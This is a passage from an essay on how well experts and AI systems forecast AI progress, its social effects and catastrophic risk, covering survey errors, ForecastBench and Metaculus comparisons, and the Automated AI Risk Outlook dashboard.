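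Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who sees the first rise as only a two-point gain will expect another two points.

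The forecast of AI-assisted work needs a different explanation, because the panel saw an outdated baseline of 2.0 percent. An answer of 4 percent therefore meant that the share would double. If the actual figure of 5.7 percent is comparable with the revised baseline of 4.1 percent, the share grew by about 39 percent, so the experts overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

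The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A median of 2054 allows for some chance of early success, so one early solution doesn't prove the researchers wrong. But in the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5 percent chance of a solution that year.

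Large effects on employment and economic growth had not appeared by October 2026, and most forecasters, including Todd, had expected this.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating social change?

Forecasters who expected a calm economy were right, but some had better reasons than others. Those who thought AI would be too weak to disturb the job market underestimated AI, so their correct forecast about jobs gives little support to their view of 2035. The calm better supports forecasters who thought firms would need years to reorganize around even excellent AI, because their reasoning didn't depend on AI staying weak.

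The errors about AI do matter for forecasts of its social effects. If AI causes those effects and arrives early, then a panel that understands the effects perfectly will still expect them too late. Researchers can estimate the correction from conditional forecasts. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and their answers implied yearly growth of about 2.5 percent up to 2030. Raising that chance to 50 percent, with 40 percent for moderate and 10 percent for slow progress, gives

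0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 ≈ 2.9.

A large error about AI would change the growth forecast by only 0.4 points. The forecast depends much more on how the economists expect AI to affect the economy, and benchmark results don't test that.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy in one area is a weak guide to another. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Bright Line Watch's political scientists made the opposite error, expecting about twice as many bad events for US democracy as occurred, so adjusting every forecast toward faster change would make theirs worse.

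Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI have done much better on technology than on politics and culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and its estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and AI that shifts people's political views. Propaganda increased less than Kokotajlo feared, the internet didn't split, and he now says he was probably wrong about persuasion. In the later scenario *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, China centralizes its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete.

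Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend a steady curve of computing power or test scores, but have no such curve for how voters will react to job losses. This is plausible, though the evidence is a few predictions that Nardo sorted after the fact. Political forecasts can also succeed over short periods. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch launched a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus about threats to US democracy in 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, the five events that forecasters considered most likely had all happened, but so had two that they had given a 13 and a 7 percent chance.

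In their mistaken political forecasts, Kokotajlo and Bright Line Watch's experts both expected more change than occurred. A researcher studying gradual disempowerment might therefore have good reason to move up their estimate of when software will be able to do most office work, but not of when governments will stop listening to voters.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 today, but there are some partial checks.

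One way to test such judgements is to score near-term indicators that should move early if the expert's explanation is right. An expert who thinks that companies will need fewer and fewer people could forecast the leading AI companies' value per employee. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this in late 2025, when the figure was $14.2 million. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. For 2026, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of $13 million or less and a one-in-four chance of $21 million or more. If the value stays flat for years, that counts against the explanation. If it rises, the cause could also be a stock-market bubble, so a second indicator is needed, such as labor's share of income. Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 will help, including one on labor force participation in rich countries.

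Such indicators may still settle little, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk expected of their own questions for 2030.

Researchers can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other. If she gives a 10 percent chance that labor's share of income will drop below 50 percent at some point by 2035, she can't consistently give 8 percent for 2045. An answer of 12 percent is possible but odd, because it implies that the risk is about 1 percent a year until 2035 and then only about 0.2 percent a year, just as AI becomes more capable. Researchers can ask her whether she meant that. Consistency doesn't make a forecast accurate, since someone who answers zero to every question is also consistent.

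Another check is to ask experts to predict each other's answers. Suppose an economist gives a 30 percent chance that most voters will lose their influence by 2050, and predicts that her colleagues' median will be 10 percent. If the median is 12 percent, she evidently knows what they think but disagrees. If she instead predicts 40 percent, she may never have heard their arguments.

The tournament asked participants to predict others' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower estimates of existential risk. This doesn't show that the risk is low, because the exercise measures knowledge of opinion rather than whether the opinion is right. People often assume that others think as they do, so in a group where most estimates are low, people with low estimates can seem better at judging others' views.

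### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer the same questions as human panels, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes its regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when the systems submit their forecasts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

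This parity also came early. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI has not yet clearly beaten it, and many respondents doubted that doing so would mean much, because the benchmark has many questions about weather, sports and financial data.

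Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points per question behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

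de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company.

AI forecasters have shown both strengths and weaknesses on political questions. Bright Line Watch compared three of them with the Metaculus crowd. The crowd gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign by the end of 2026. Two of the AI systems answered 99 and 100 percent because they had found a former vice admiral who was already running for Congress, and Metaculus then settled the question. In four other cases, one or both of these two systems gave high probabilities based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient.

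The AI systems and the crowd mostly agreed in their forecasts for 2027 and 2028, with large exceptions. The crowd gave a 66 percent chance that the sitting president's wealth would reach at least four times its level before the presidency, while the AI systems gave between 14 and 31 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because the forecasts in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) are dated between June 16 and August 11.

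There is less evidence on conditional questions, which matter most for slow risks. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the task. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. On one of Bright Line Watch's conditional questions, an AI system's written reasoning showed that it had not assumed the stated event had happened. Human experts may have made the same mistake, but this can't be checked because they gave no written reasons.

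### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' catastrophe forecasts. It uses the median forecast of four models. In the table, which is based on the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The experts, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered similar questions in May and June.

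| | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Both sets of answers meet basic requirements for coherence, since the probabilities rise with time and AI-caused catastrophes are never more likely than catastrophes in general. Subtracting the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 from that of any catastrophe by then gives the chance of a catastrophe without an AI-caused one, which is about 2.5 percent for the models and 2.2 percent for the experts. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but they suggest that the disagreement between the two groups is almost entirely about AI. The models' answers also imply a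 yearly risk from AI of about 0.3 percent between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards.

The dashboard's great advantage is that models can answer hundreds of related questions every week, which no human panel would do. They also forecast AI-enabled human disempowerment and how the risks change with AI's capabilities. When each model assumed that AI would score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for a capability index in March 2027, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. As with human experts' forecasts, this doesn't show that faster progress causes the extra risk.

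Agreement between the models is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because models trained on similar text may share errors. At launch, two of the four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their estimates also didn't agree closely, with the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute cites the result on ForecastBench as a reason to take AIRO's forecasts seriously. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already disputed that result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often. Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions,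 so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. But Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, which is the human baseline.

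These objections have a commercial motive, and the Metaculus results counter some of them, because people and AI systems faced the same questions there at the same time. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters. His strongest point concerns subjects with little data, such as how institutions behave, where nobody has directly compared people with AI systems. Forecasts of people's influence over government in 2050 are one example, and they have no market price for a model to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with quantile questions. These would let it compare people and AI systems on how far an indicator will move, as well as on whether an event will happen.
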